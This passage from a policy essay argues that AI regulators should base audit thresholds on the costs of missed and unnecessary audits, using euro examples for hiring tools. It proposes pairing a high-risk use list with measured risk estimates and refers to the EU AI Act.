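A regulator that doesn't state the costs of each kind of mistake still chooses how to weigh them. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three AI conferences and found that the most common measure at two of them was accuracy, the share of correct answers. Accuracy gives both kinds of mistake equal weight, so the best cutoff is 50 per cent. At that cutoff, the regulator wouldn't audit a hiring tool with a 40 per cent chance of needing an audit, even though the expected cost is €72,000 without an audit and €12,000 with one.

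Nobody knows these costs exactly, but a range may be enough. If missing a bad hiring tool costs between €80,000 and €380,000, the threshold for an audit lies between 5 and 20 per cent. The regulator can leave alone any tool below 5 per cent and audit any above 20 per cent, so people need to debate only those in between.

A threshold based on costs also makes mistakes near the boundary less serious. If a hiring tool has a 9 per cent probability of needing an audit, leaving it alone has an expected cost of €16,200 and auditing it €18,200, so the wrong choice costs only €2,000 more. A provider may still understate its figures to avoid the audit. The formula also assumes that the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about one in ten systems rated at 10 per cent needs an audit. For most AI harms, nobody has the records to check either this assumption or the tiers.

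Measuring every system would be far too expensive, so it makes sense to combine a coarse tier with a measured estimate. A simple list identifies the systems that could do serious harm, and only those are measured. The severity-first approach that Gasiola and colleagues describe saves effort in the same way. At the invented costs used earlier, €5,000 per system for a list and €50,000 for scenarios, measuring 10,000 systems would cost €500 million. Checking them all against a list and measuring only the 1,000 it identifies would cost €100 million.

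The list should err toward including too much, because measurement can release a harmless system from some duties but can't help with a dangerous one left off the list. The list would have to apply to uses as well as products, so a company that sells one assistant for everything would need measurements for hiring and emergency calls but not for recipes.

The EU AI Act already lists high-risk uses, but a good test result doesn't reduce the requirements for a listed system. A regulator could adjust some duties according to measured risk, such as how many calls a dispatcher has to check, and keep others, such as record-keeping, for every listed system in case the risk estimate is wrong. A call centre that changed its software or cut its night staff would have to measure the risk again.
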